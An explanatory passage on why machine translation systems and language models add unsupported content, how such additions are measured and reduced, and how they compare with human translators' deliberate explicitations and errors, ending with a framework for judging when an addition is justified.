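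Language identification also makes mistakes. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, ran the language identifier fastText on all the systems' output. For Serbian in Latin script, it flagged more than 10% of examples as being in the wrong language for 13 systems. Most of these appear to be false alarms, because fastText recognised the same text as Serbian once the researchers had converted it to Cyrillic. For Marathi, the alarms were more often real, and some output was mostly Hindi. A system could also refuse 5% of its segments in English and stay below the 10% threshold.

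A search for stock phrases such as "I cannot translate", "Note:" or "more formally" would find many of the printed examples, provided that the list covers every target language. The search should skip phrases that also occur in the source, since a manual may itself contain the word "Note:". Checking length can also identify empty responses and those with two versions, which are about twice as long as expected. An LLM can look for what these rules miss, as Gemini did for Briakou and colleagues.

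All these checks work because refusals and comments do not resemble the text around them. They would not find "for repairs".

### What WMT has changed since 2024

After the 2024 task, WMT's organisers said they should tell annotators to penalise verbose output and should strengthen the prompt for LLMs. The 2025 task removed one of the main triggers by giving models whole documents, divided into segments of roughly 100 words, so they no longer had to translate a line like "*freezer" without its context. If a response did not preserve the paragraph breaks, the organisers had the model translate the document paragraph by paragraph. The same would happen if a model added a comment as a separate paragraph.

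GPT-4.1 was able to translate 97% of the material as whole documents, Claude 4 68% and Llama-3.1-8B only 27%. In their section on error cases, Kocmi and colleagues discuss output in the wrong language, copied source text and responses that consisted of the word "FAILED", but not comments or refusals.

In 2026, each text came with instructions on how to translate it. Systems could ignore them, but under the WMT (2026) task description, failing to follow them would count as a translation error. Tom Kocmi, one of the organisers, explained that annotators would see the same instructions as the systems. His examples in *Questions about WMT26 General MT and MT Test Suites* (2026) include keeping HTML tags intact, producing valid JSON (a structured data format) and leaving hashtags untranslated.

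The instructions serve as a short brief, telling a model to copy HTML tags, for example. A comment before a JSON document would make the output invalid. One of Kocmi's examples tells systems not to reproduce errors in the source, which permits corrections that annotators might otherwise mark as wrong. But neither the task description nor Kocmi's message mentions refusals, comments or alternative versions. Unless the instructions for a text forbid notes, annotators still have to decide for themselves whether a helpful note is an error.

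## Why language models invent content, and how human error compares

A translation model can write an unsupported phrase such as "closed for repairs" when the words it has already written influence its next words more than the French notice does. Experiments have linked such failures to mismatched training data, to LLMs not starting the translation, and to details such as quotation marks in the source. Professional translators also add content that isn't in the source, and in one large comparison they were penalised more for it than machines were.

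### What the source contributes to each word

To see how much a word owes to the source, Dale and colleagues compared its probability with and without the source:

log p(y_t | y_<t, x) − log p(y_t | y_<t)

The table extends the earlier example to more words of "On 14 July, the town hall is closed for repairs", again with invented probabilities.

| Next word | With the French | Without the French | Difference in logs |
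|---|---|---|---|
| July | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| hall | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| closed | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.81 |
| for | 0.04 | 0.15 | −1.32 |
| repairs | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

"Closed" depends even more on the French than "July" does, because the English before it could continue in many other ways. The French makes "for" less likely, because the notice ends there and a full stop fits better.

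Like the invented "repairs", "hall" and "is" have small differences, but both are correct. "Hall" is very common after "town", and English grammar calls for a verb after "the town hall". Function words, such as articles, prepositions and auxiliary verbs, often have small differences because the surrounding grammar makes them likely. A small difference shows only that the source did not help to predict the word. A detector that flagged every small difference would flag much of any fluent sentence.

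*Controlled Hallucinations* (2020), a study of text written from tables of facts, uses a stricter rule. A word counts as unsupported only if the model with the source would have predicted a different word and the model without the source gave the actual word a higher probability. In one example, a table lists a person's profession but not their nationality, and the text calls them "a french writer". The model with the table predicts the profession next, so it gives "french" a lower probability than the model without the table does. Under this rule, "hall" and "is" would pass and "for" would count as unsupported. "Repairs" would narrowly pass, because both models give it the same probability.

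The difference can also guide a model as it writes. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) starts from the idea that models give frequent words too much probability, which favours generic text whatever the input. When the model is very uncertain about the next word, the method lowers each candidate's score according to how probable the word would be without the source. This leaves words the model is sure of, such as "hall", unaffected.

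The town hall example also shows how a model can invent content even when the source text makes that content less likely. Suppose a full stop after "closed" has a probability of 0.90 with the French and 0.20 without it. A full stop is then 0.20 / 0.15 = 1.3 times as likely as "for" without the French and 0.90 / 0.04 = 22.5 times as likely with it, so the French raises the likelihood of a full stop relative to "for" by a factor of about 17. Suppose another model was trained on notices that nearly always give a reason, so that without the French, "for" is 20 times as likely as a full stop. If the French has the same effect on this model, "for" is still 20 / 17 = 1.2 times as likely, and the model will probably write it.

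Experiments on NMT models show that the preceding words can strongly influence a translation. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that when models had to continue a random opening in the target language, the source's influence dropped sharply at every later position, even when the opening was a single token. Ferrando and colleagues placed an unknown-word marker at the start of a translation and found that when this caused their bilingual model to hallucinate, the model made little use of the source.

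Something similar happens in simultaneous translation, where a system starts translating before it has the whole source sentence. *On the Hallucination in Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2024) found that words relying more on the preceding target words were more likely to be hallucinations. This pattern has exceptions, such as the English–Chinese hallucinations in which Xu and colleagues found a slightly higher contribution from the source than usual.

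### What bad training pairs do

Raunak and colleagues looked for the causes of hallucination in an NMT model's training data. They first tested whether a model is more fragile on sentences it has memorised. To measure memorisation, they trained ten small models on different random subsets of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. A pair's memorisation value is the average score on that pair for models trained on it, minus the average for models that were not. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.15, the value is 0.80, which suggests that the models trained on the pair memorised it. One of the most memorised pairs was "mjam" repeated four times, translated as "gobble" repeated four times.

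They then took the 100 most memorised pairs and 100 random ones, and put each of 30 common words in front of the German sentences. Of the memorised sentences, 51 produced at least one hallucination, compared with one of the random sentences. The gap depended on the scoring method, and narrowed to eight against four when the score counted only translations that matched the reference exactly.

They suspected that hallucinations that occur without tampering come from training pairs whose two sides do not match. They added 21,000 such pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total, in four patterns, and had each model translate 21 sentences. The table shows how many translations were hallucinations, except in the third row, which counts only repetitive hallucinations.

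| Mismatched pairs added | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 21,000 sources, each with its own unrelated translation | 7 | 3 |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 unrelated translations | 16 | 10 |
| 21,000 sources sharing 21 unrelated translations | 9 | 2 |
| 21 sources, each with one unrelated translation repeated 1,000 times | Wrong translations reproduced exactly | Wrong translations reproduced exactly |

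When many source sentences shared a translation, eight of the nine German–English hallucinations were exact copies of a sentence from the training data, although the model had never seen any of the 21 source sentences. It translated one German sentence, about an unpleasant situation that the speakers wanted to avoid in future, as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". Shared translations may also explain why "The staff were very friendly and helpful" appeared so often as the translation of unrelated sentences in the German–English corpus.

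When a source had many different translations, the model tended to produce loops of common phrases. For the same German sentence, it wrote that the US "has been in the past two decades" and that the world "has been in the past". In both patterns, the source gives no useful information about the translation, so the model can rely on little except which words are common.

An ordinary quality test would not have revealed the problem. The German–English model trained on clean data had a BLEU score of 33.65 out of 100, and the other four scored between 33.26 and 34.03.

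Bad pairs can also spread from one model to another, because developers often train new models on existing models' translations. Raunak and colleagues had their German–English models translate the original training data, then estimated the number of hallucinations with an automatic rule. The rule flags repetition and different sources with the same translation, so the counts are rough. It found 41 suspected cases in the original human translations, 120 in the clean model's output and 688 in the output of the model with shared translations.

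All these models were small and learned only from sentence pairs. The results show the effects mismatched pairs can have, but do not explain why an LLM trained mostly on ordinary text replies to a sentence instead of translating it.

### When an LLM does not start translating

*Finding the Translation Switch* (January 2026) looks for an answer inside Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. At each layer, the model represents a token as a vector of 2,304 numbers, which are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a vector as a weighted sum of features, most of which have a weight of zero at any one time. The researchers used autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer and searched for those that start a translation:

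1. They ran 98 translation prompts and kept every feature that was active in at least 60% of them at the end of the source text, at the name of the target language or at the end of the prompt. This left 1,004 features.
2. They forced each feature to a high value and recorded the direction in which this moved the vector.
3. They kept only groups of features that moved it in almost the same direction. This left 45.

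The third step shows that the remaining features are alike, but not that they have anything to do with translation. The evidence for that comes from changing them. When the researchers set the selected features in layer 25 to zero, the hallucination rate in English–Chinese translation rose by 48 percentage points, from 19% to about 67%. Doubling a single feature in layer 12 had the opposite effect, and it also worked in three languages that they had not used to find it:

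| English into | Unchanged model | One feature doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Russian | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| Japanese | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 29.5% |

Doubling the feature also made the model more likely to begin with a label such as "Translation:". In Arabic, the share of outputs with such a label rose from 46% to 77%. The researchers think the label commits the model to the task. If so, the influence of preceding words helps here, since the most likely text after "Translation:" is a translation. But the label is also extra text that someone has to remove.

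These rates use a definition of hallucination that includes any failure to follow the translation instruction. An LLM judged the output using four prompts, which covered text unrelated to the source, untranslated content, repetition and the wrong language. None of them covered added details. Under the prompt for unrelated text, the judge had to accept an imperfect translation if its meaning still corresponded to the source, so "closed for repairs" would probably pass all four tests. In the printed examples, the unchanged model chats with the user, expands on the topic or continues the source text. The switch may explain failures like these, but the experiments do not show whether it affects a false detail in an otherwise correct translation.

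The researchers also used the features to choose training data. Training on 20,000 random English–Chinese pairs cut Gemma-2-2B's hallucination rate from 19.2% to 3.6%. The rate was 2.1% with high-quality pairs, and 0.9% with high-quality pairs that barely activated the switch features. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model to translate, rather than from selecting the pairs. Features from Gemma-2-2B also helped to choose data for a larger Gemma model, but they gave no advantage with a Llama model.

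### Source triggers and training on a model's own failures

*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025), an Apple study, used ALMA-7B-R, an LLM descended from Llama 2 and already specialised in translation. The model translated English news into Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese, and its hallucination rates ranged from about 0.01% for German to 0.46% for Chinese.

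Tang and colleagues noticed that many of the English sentences behind these hallucinations contained quotation marks, web addresses or online handles, or words in capitals. They tested each feature in each language. Quotation marks were significantly linked to hallucination in Chinese, Czech and Russian, web addresses only in Chinese, and capitals in Czech and Russian. With 15 tests, the result for capitals in Czech (p = 0.02) could be due to chance. They found no significant link in Icelandic or German, but German had only about 40 hallucinations, too few to rule one out. The tests do not measure how much each feature raises the risk or explain why.

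The sentences that caused hallucinations were mostly different for each language, and Tang and colleagues concluded that there are no strong triggers common to all the languages. Still, some sentences do seem to be difficult in more than one language. In one set of about half a million sentences, 2,178 caused a hallucination in Chinese and 202 in Czech. Seventeen caused one in both, when about one would be expected by chance.

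To reduce hallucinations, they trained the model on pairs of translations, one to prefer and one to avoid. They built these pairs without human labels:

1. The model translated between two and ten million English sentences into each language.
2. BLASER-QE, the detector that did well on HalOmi, scored each translation from 1 to 5 for similarity of meaning. A score of 2.5 or lower counted as a hallucination.
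3. For each hallucination, the model produced 40 new translations, and LaBSE picked the one closest to the source.
4. If the new translation passed the BLASER-QE test, it became the preferred one and the hallucination became the one to avoid.

Native speakers only checked the threshold, confirming severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones. The process yielded 671 pairs for German and 8,349 for Chinese, with the other languages in between.

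In simplified form, training minimised the following loss:

−log p(good | x) − log σ(β log [p(good | x) / p(bad | x)])

σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term falls as the good translation becomes more likely. The second falls as it becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Both terms are necessary. With only the second, the number of Russian hallucinations in a development set rose from 186 to 83,836, perhaps because a model can improve the ratio by making both translations less likely. With only the first, the average hallucination rate fell from 0.127% to 0.078%. With both, it fell to 0.005%.

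The final model also trained on ALMA's original preference data, which is about general quality. The table shows how many hallucinations BLASER-QE found in about half a million test sentences.

| English into | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2,192 | 80 | 96% |
| Icelandic | 388 | 35 | 91% |
| Russian | 196 | 0 | 100% |
| Czech | 179 | 4 | 98% |
| German | 39 | 1 | 97% |

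Overall quality hardly changed. The average COMET score was 81.8 before training and 81.6 afterwards, although it fell to 80.8 when the model trained on the hallucination pairs alone. Hallucinations also fell by an average of 89% in French, Italian and Spanish, which had no training pairs.

These reductions apply mainly to severe failures. Between 58% and 86% of the original hallucinations, depending on the language, were repetitive. Tang and colleagues also used BLASER-QE both to select the training pairs and to measure the result, so the model may partly have learned to score well on it. A separate check that counted repeated phrases confirmed the improvement, but it could not detect inventions without repetition. With the BLASER-QE cut-off raised from 2.5 to 3, which includes milder cases, the average reduction was 75%, and only 44% in German. A translation with "for repairs" at the end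 would probably score above both cut-offs, so the study provides little evidence about inventions of that size.

### How often people add things

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark errors in human and machine translations from WMT's 2020 news task. Each minor error cost one point and each major error five. The few segments too garbled for anyone to mark individual errors were labelled "non-translation" and cost 25. These are the average points per segment, so lower is better:

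| Type of error | English–German: human | English–German: machine | Chinese–English: human | Chinese–English: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.025 |
| Omission | 0.070 | 0.091 | 0.646 | 0.505 |
| Mistranslation | 0.296 | 1.285 | 1.687 | 3.218 |
| Non-translation | 0.003 | 0.083 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| All errors | 0.829 | 2.408 | 3.525 | 5.327 |

Human translations were much better than machine translations overall, but their penalties for additions were nearly three times as high in English–German and more than four times as high in Chinese–English. In English–German, a penalty of 0.067 points per segment corresponds to between 13 additions per 1,000 segments (if all were major) and 67 (if all were minor). Freitag and colleagues suggest that people add words to make a translation more fluent. Some of the additions may have been deliberate clarifications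 that the annotators did not accept.

Non-translation, by contrast, is more common in machine output. The English–German figures correspond to about one machine segment in 300 and one human segment in 8,000. Humans also produce unsupported words and phrases, but almost all the segments that fail completely come from machines. The machines were NMT systems from 2020, though, and humans and machines have since swapped places in some rankings.

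Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, counted the errors that annotators had marked in WMT's human translations from 2022 to 2024. In the first two years, a human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs, but in 2024 the best machine translation beat the human ones in all three language pairs. Additions appeared in all nine sets of human translations, at a median rate of 21.7 per 1,000 segments, and about half of the additions were major errors.

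This rate is not comparable with the much lower one in the search behind HalloMTBench, which found one case per 3,000 translations. WMT's annotators could mark a single extra word, whereas HalloMTBench left out minor additions and any that the LLM judges missed. Kim and colleagues report the rate of additions only for human translations, although WMT's annotators also marked machine translations in the same years, which would allow a fair comparison.

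*Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, now an old model, with junior, mid-level and senior translators on sentences translated between Chinese and English, Russian and English, and Chinese and Hindi. The human translators could not use machine translation. Annotators marked errors without knowing who had made them. They used separate labels for additions and for machine hallucination, defined as gibberish, repetition or content unrelated to the source.

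GPT-4 had almost no errors of the second kind. Additions were among the senior translators' five most common types of error, but not among GPT-4's. The senior translators still made the fewest errors overall. Yan and colleagues warn that each translator had different weaknesses, so the number of additions may partly reflect individual habits.

Interpreters have less time than translators, and the available studies suggest that they omit content more often than they add it. In *An analysis of errors in Chinese–Spanish sight translation by Chinese university students*, students translating a written text aloud made 2,363 substitutions, 492 omissions and 68 additions, so additions made up 2.3% of all errors. Of these additions, 31 were grammatical, which suggests that many did not introduce invented facts.

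The review *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* found that omissions were the most common interpreting error in hospitals, and that professionals made fewer errors with possible clinical consequences than relatives or friends did. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters on the Accuracy*, a study of only 20 patients in an emergency department, found that non-professionals made more additions and omissions when interpreting from Azeri into Persian than in the other direction.

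### Whether people and models add things for the same reasons

Yan and colleagues give one example of what they call human hallucination. In an English sentence about sport, a player called Daley was "entering his 2nd year". A human translator wrote in Chinese that Daley was two years old. GPT-4 translated the phrase literally, which sounded unnatural but did not misstate his age.

Translating "2nd year" as "two years old" would probably be a mistranslation under HalOmi's rules, because it is easy to see how one became the other. Yan and colleagues suggest that the translator misunderstood the phrase, followed everyday usage or did not think about it long enough. They also say that people tend to fill in gaps when the source gives too little information. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024), an earlier version of the study, they called this "human imagination".

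A person who guesses at Daley's age and a model that writes "for repairs" both add something plausible that is not in the source. The translator's error began with misreading particular words, but a model can make an error without such a misreading, by repeating a sentence from its training data or continuing a phrase it has started. None of the human studies describes a translator who wrote the same hotel review for dozens of unrelated sentences.

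Fatigue is another plausible cause of human additions. Yan and colleagues mention that GPT-4 does not get tired, but they did not measure whether tired translators add more. None of these studies compares the causes of human and machine additions on the same texts. Error labels show what is wrong with a translation, not what caused the error. To investigate a model's errors, researchers can remove the source from its input and recalculate the probability of every word. For a human translation, they would need other evidence, such as the translator's own explanation or a comparison of work from the beginning and end of a long shift.

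## What human translators add on purpose, and when an addition is justified

Human translators add some words by accident and others because their readers need them to understand the text. A French text can call someone the brother of Dominique de Villepin without explaining who de Villepin is. An English translator may write "brother of the former French Prime Minister Dominique de Villepin", because few English readers know the name. Han, Boyd-Graber and Carpuat (2023), in *Bridging Background Knowledge Gaps in Translation with Automatic Explicitation*, collected additions like this one and built a system to generate them.

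### Kinds of explicitation

Vinay and Darbelnet defined explicitation in 1958, but Becher (2011), in *Explicitation and implicitation in translation*, finds their definition too vague and complains that researchers have used the word for quite different things. Becher calls a text explicit when it puts into words something the reader might have inferred from the text, the situation or general knowledge. Explicitation occurs when a translation is more explicit than its source.

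The translation scholar Kinga Klaudy distinguishes four types, which Becher illustrates:

- Obligatory explicitation follows from grammar. Spanish has two verbs for "to be", so a translator from English must pick one and thereby give more information than the English does.
- Optional explicitation follows from style. English companies write about "our people", but German ones prefer "unsere Mitarbeiter" ("our employees").
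- Pragmatic explicitation supplies background. "Die Alster" becomes "the lake Alster" for readers who don't know Hamburg.
- Translation-inherent explicitation supposedly comes from the act of translating itself. Becher could not work out what an example would look like, and found none in Klaudy's article.

The last type goes back to Shoshana Blum-Kulka, who proposed in 1986 that translations tend to be more explicit than their sources, whatever the two languages are. She suggested that translators have to interpret a text before translating it, and that some of that interpretation ends up in the translation. If so, some extra words would be a normal by-product of translating, even where the translator had no reason to add them.

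Becher objects that Blum-Kulka never explained why interpretation should make translations more explicit. Finding that translations are more explicit would not show that interpretation is the cause, because the cause could be something else, such as a habit of simplifying. Becher compares this to a wartime statistic showing that bombers were more accurate when they met more enemy fighters, but only because both the fighters and the bombers could see better in clear weather.

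Becher then compared English and German business texts with their translations in both directions, marking by hand where each translation was more explicit than its source and where it was less so. Differences in grammar, style and culture accounted for essentially all the additions. They also explained why translators often add more than they leave out.

In an example that Becher takes from the linguist Monika Doherty, the English "Theorists have tried two schemes" becomes "Bisher ist mit zwei Hypothesen gearbeitet worden", roughly "So far, two hypotheses have been worked with". A literal version sounds wrong in German, so the translator uses the passive, which leaves the first position in the sentence free. "Bisher" ("so far") fills it better than an empty "es" ("it") would. An annotator comparing the sentences word by word could mark "theorists" as omitted and "so far" as added, but the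 translator has invented nothing, because the English tense already implies "so far".

Becher's evidence comes from one language pair and one kind of text. But it suggests that a good addition usually has a reason that someone can state and a reviewer can look for.

### Finding explained names in Wikipedia

Han and colleagues looked for pragmatic explicitation around names. They used WikiMatrix, a collection of roughly matching sentences from different language editions of Wikipedia, and chose it partly because it is untidy. A cleaner collection would contain mostly literal translations. Their search had five steps:

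1. Word alignment picked out English words with no counterpart in the French, Polish or Spanish sentence.
2. The researchers kept those words if they stood within three words of a name and also appeared in Wikipedia's content about that name.
3. They kept only names with a much closer tie to the source language's community than to the English-speaking one.
4. They dropped names with Wikipedia pages in more than 250 languages, since everyone knows the Eiffel Tower.
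5. Three translators judged whether each remaining candidate explained something that the source's readers would already know.

The rule for the third step is

prop(e | source) − prop(e | target) > τ

where e is the name, prop is a measure of how close it is to a language community, and τ is a threshold. At first the measure was the number of links in Wikidata, a database of facts, between the name and a country where the language is spoken, with a minus sign in front. De Villepin is one link from France, which gives −1. If the nearest English-speaking country were three links away, its value would be −3. The difference would be 2, which is above the threshold of 1, so the name would qualify. In practice, the researchers simply checked for a direct link to the source country. They later added two more measures, the length of the name's Wikipedia page in each language and the number of links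 to it.

| | French | Polish | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs searched | 29,826 | 21,392 | 28,900 |
| Candidates judged | 460 | 244 | 220 |
| Accepted by at least one translator | 236 | 111 | 73 |
| Accepted by at least two | 116 | 67 | 44 |

The final 227 examples make up about 0.3% of the sentence pairs. Most often, the English added a nationality, especially to a place. Agreement between the translators was fairly high, with kappas of 0.66 to 0.74, largely because all three rejected 504 of the candidates. Of the 420 that at least one translator accepted, 193 got only one vote, so even professionals from the right country often disagreed about whether a narrow type of addition was an explicitation.

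It is also unclear whether translators wrote any of these sentences, because Wikipedia does not record whether an English sentence was translated from the French, the French from the English, or neither. The examples show how people describe the same thing to different audiences, which is similar to translation but not quite the same.

### Whether the explanations help

Han and colleagues' system uses a tuned version of the rule above to decide which names to explain. It then copies an explanation from Wikidata or Wikipedia instead of writing one, to prevent hallucination. For the river Sambre, the short explanation is "Sambre river", the medium one is "Sambre, river in France and Belgium", and the long one is a footnote of up to three sentences.

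Translators rated the system's work on Polish–English quiz questions from 0 to 1. The decision to explain a name scored 0.71 on average. The explanations scored 0.63 when short, 0.82 when medium and 0.95 when long. Some were pointless, such as "Warsaw, the capital of Poland". Another, "Sejny, city and urban gmina of Poland", used a Polish administrative term that itself needs explaining. The system also wrote "Augustów, Sejny, Poland", which is wrong, so copying from a database did not rule out errors.

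A second test used quiz questions that are available in two languages and reveal their clues gradually. A good explanation should help someone who lacks the background more than someone who has it, so Han and colleagues had Llama, an early open LLM, answer the questions in both languages, with and without medium-length explanations. The early-answer score estimates the chance that the model answers before a typical human player.

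| Questions | Measure | Original language: without → with | English: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish–English | Early-answer score | 0.12 → 0.13 | 0.10 → 0.15 |
| Polish–English | Accuracy on full question | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.42 |
| Spanish–English | Early-answer score | 0.11 → 0.18 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
| Spanish–English | Accuracy on full question | 0.40 → 0.41 | 0.47 → 0.47 |

The Polish results fit the prediction well, though the sample is small. The system chose 62 names to explain, and the percentages correspond to a rise from 15 to 26 correct answers in English. The Spanish results are less convincing. The early-answer score rose by 0.07 in Spanish and 0.08 in English, so the explanations helped almost as much in Spanish, whose speakers supposedly didn't need them. Llama may have known less about Spain than Spanish readers do, or the explanations may just have been useful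 hints.

Some explanations contained the answer, and longer ones did so more often. The extra words also take up a human reader's time but not the model's. And an addition can be useful without being justified. For example, "closed for repairs" might also help someone answer a question about the town hall.

### Units, schools and institutions

Translators adapt more than names. In *PETra*, Osmelak, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) labelled 3,754 explicitations in about 3,000 sentence pairs from TED talks and the European Parliament. The largest group, 1,722 cases, is conversions between systems, such as miles to kilometres or American school years to European ones. Another 992 concern names. Most of the rest explain terms or wordplay, and a small group adds other background. For example, one Spanish translator noted that Monterey is in California and was hosting the conference.

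Osmelak and colleagues also trained a classifier to find explicitations. It reached an accuracy of about 0.82 in Portuguese and Dutch, two languages it had not trained on. But their annotators discarded mistranslations and mismatched sentences, so the classifier was trained to distinguish explicitation from literal translation but not from invention.

### Purpose, and loyalty to the author

In the late 1970s, the German scholar Hans Vermeer gave translators a general reason to depart from the source. According to his skopos theory, named after the Greek word for aim, the purpose of a translation determines how to translate. One source can therefore have several correct translations, as with the town hall notice in a tourist leaflet and in a court exhibit.

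Because a purpose could otherwise justify any change, Christiane Nord, another German scholar, added a limit that she called loyalty. Translators have obligations to the author and the readers as well as to the client, and should not make an author say something contrary to what the author meant. If a publisher wants a hostile review turned into praise, for example, the translator should argue or refuse, even though the change would serve the publisher's purpose.

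In Nord's sense, translators owe loyalty to people, whereas fidelity is a relation between two texts. A literal translation can therefore be disloyal. For example, translating "break a leg" word for word might make a friendly actor sound threatening.

### The case for adding nothing

In some texts, the author's omissions matter as much as their words. A contract may contain a vague term because the parties couldn't agree on a clearer one, and a translator who clarifies it decides the question for them. If a witness says "he took it", the court should not read "he took the wallet", even if "it" seems obviously to mean the wallet. If a patient describes pressure in the chest, the translator should not call it pain, because the difference may matter to the doctor. In a reference work, an added fact can end up next to a citation that doesn't support it, which misleads readers who rely on the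 citation even if the fact is correct.

When a translator works an explanation smoothly into the text, readers have no reason to suspect that the author didn't write it. If the translator leaves an unfamiliar name unexplained, readers can still look it up. A footnote or bracketed note gives the same help as an addition without changing the author's words.

Skopos theorists can accept nearly all of this, because a court or a hospital usually needs exact reproduction. Even in legal translation, purpose matters. In its error scheme, Transius, the University of Geneva's centre for legal and institutional translation, assesses terminology by whether it is adequate for the translation's purpose, and the penalty for an error can vary with that purpose. Some medical texts also need adapting. For example, a blood sugar reading of 126 mg/dL means little to a patient whose meter would show it as 7.0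 mmol/L.

The harder disagreement is about texts without a brief, which must include most of what people paste into translation software. A strict default against additions seems safer for these texts, because readers are more likely to notice a missing explanation than an unwanted addition. The drawback is that a name like de Villepin, left unexplained, will mean nothing to many readers.

### What MQM counts as an addition

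MQM, the industry's error scheme, treats additions as errors unless they are authorised. The MQM Community Group's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Issue Types* (2018) defines an addition as text in the target that is "not present in the source". Its example is part of another translation that someone pasted in by mistake. An explanation such as "the French national holiday" also fits this definition, but it is not an error if the brief permits explanations, because addition is a subtype of accuracy and MQM's exemption for authorised differences applies to it.

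The W3C glossary also defines an error by reference to the specifications. It uses "issue" for a problem that software has flagged but no human evaluator has yet confirmed. In those terms, a hallucination detector finds issues, and someone with the brief has to decide which are errors.

MQM also counts adapting too little as an error. The MQM Community Group gives the example of a Hungarian novel, full of Hungarian pop culture references, translated into French for Quebec. If readers there can't understand the references, keeping them is an error, and under the example's specifications, the translator should replace them with Quebec ones. Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality* describes an international standard that similarly treats accuracy and audience appropriateness as separate categories.

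In practice, whoever sets up the evaluation decides how freely translators can add explanations without being penalised. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to MQM, explains that each project selects its own error types from a common list and weights them. If a project includes addition but leaves out every error type concerning the audience, and annotators get no brief, they will penalise every added explanation, however helpful.

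### Four questions about an addition

None of these sources gives a complete test for a justified addition. The following four questions are an untested synthesis of what the sources have in common.

1. Can the content be recovered from the source, its context or knowledge that the source's readers share?
2. Is it true?
3. Does the brief allow it, and do the new readers need it?
4. Does it leave the author's claims unchanged?

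An addition is justified if the answer to all four is yes. The questions give these results for four kinds of change:

| Change | Recoverable? | True? | Allowed and needed? | Claims unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Villepin becomes "the former French Prime Minister Dominique de Villepin" | Yes | Yes, since 2007 | In most news articles | Yes |
| An 800-pound seal becomes a 350-kilo one | Yes, by arithmetic | Roughly | Usually | Yes, if the rounding is harmless |
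| A Hungarian singer in a novel becomes a Quebec singer | No | Hard to apply to fiction | If the brief says so | Debatable |
| "The mayor resigned" becomes "The mayor resigned to avoid a scandal" | No | Possibly | No | No |

**An explained name** is the easiest case, but the explanation still needs checking. De Villepin was prime minister from 2005 to 2007, so calling him the "former prime minister" would be wrong in a translation of an article from 2006. Han and colleagues include an example in which the English adds "amid the French Revolution" to a sentence about Christmas Eve 1800, although historians usually date the end of the Revolution to 1799. The annotators accepted the addition because French readers know the period, but that doesn't make it accurate.

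The question of whether content is true applies only to background the translator adds, since the author's own mistakes belong in the translation.

**A converted unit** can be too precise or not precise enough. The 800-pound seal, from a TED talk in *PETra*, actually weighs 363 kilos. A rounder figure is fine in a talk about polar bears, but might not be for a crane operator. Converting "about 100 miles" to "161 kilometres", on the other hand, is too exact. A conversion can count as faithful if the rounding suits the text. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates fidelity with a Chinese sentence about walking ten *li*, and gives "about five kilometers" as the better translation.

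**An invented motive** is normally easy to reject, because nothing in the source points to it. But if everyone in the mayor's town knows about the scandal, the motive is recoverable from shared knowledge. It may well be true, and foreign readers might need it to understand the story. Even so, a translator who adds it attributes to the author an accusation against the mayor that the author did not make. The question about the author's claims is needed for cases like this. A translator who thinks readers should know about the scandal can explain it in a note.

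The questions are less helpful when people disagree about what readers know. Han and colleagues judged only candidates connected with France, Poland or Spain. They excluded 331 of the 791 French-language candidates because a Canadian translator might not share the background of readers in France. A translator writing for French speakers everywhere has to consider all of those readers. The split votes in their data also suggest that reasonable people will answer the first question differently.

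### Why substitutions don't fit

The questions work least well for **a replaced cultural reference**. No reader could infer a Quebec singer from a Hungarian novel, so the change fails the first question, yet under MQM it is the correct translation if the brief calls for it. The questions are designed for additions, but a substitution also removes something the author wrote, so a better first question would be whether the replacement serves the same purpose.

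Yuan and colleagues prefer "speak of the devil" as the translation of a Chinese idiom that literally says "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives", after a warlord of about 1,800 years ago. Nobody who uses the idiom is claiming that Cao Cao has arrived, so replacing him does not change what the speaker claims. In another sentence, a woman is playing the pipa, a Chinese lute, and they count "banjo" as the worse translation. The pipa is part of the scene being described, so replacing it with a banjo would change the scene.

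Songs in a novel fall somewhere in between. A Quebec song could show a character's age and taste just as well, but the original songs are also what people listened to in Hungary, and a Quebec singer on a radio in Budapest would be odd. Some translators would keep the Hungarian name and add "the singer" before it. The brief may settle the choice, or the translator may be able to ask the author.

Substitution is riskier in non-fiction. *PETra* includes "high school" translated as "Gymnasium", which in Germany is a selective academic school. It also lists the US National Institutes of Health and Germany's Robert Koch Institute as an example of institutions that differ between countries. If an American speaker thanks the National Institutes of Health for funding a study, replacing the name with the Robert Koch Institute makes the translation false.

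In one HalloMTBench example, the Chinese translation says a television box was bought on Tmall, but the English mentions no shop, so the translation added Tmall rather than substituting it for another shop. If the speaker had named Amazon, changing it to Tmall might suit an advertisement for Chinese shoppers, but in a customer review it would misreport where the customer bought the box.

### How well language models adapt when asked

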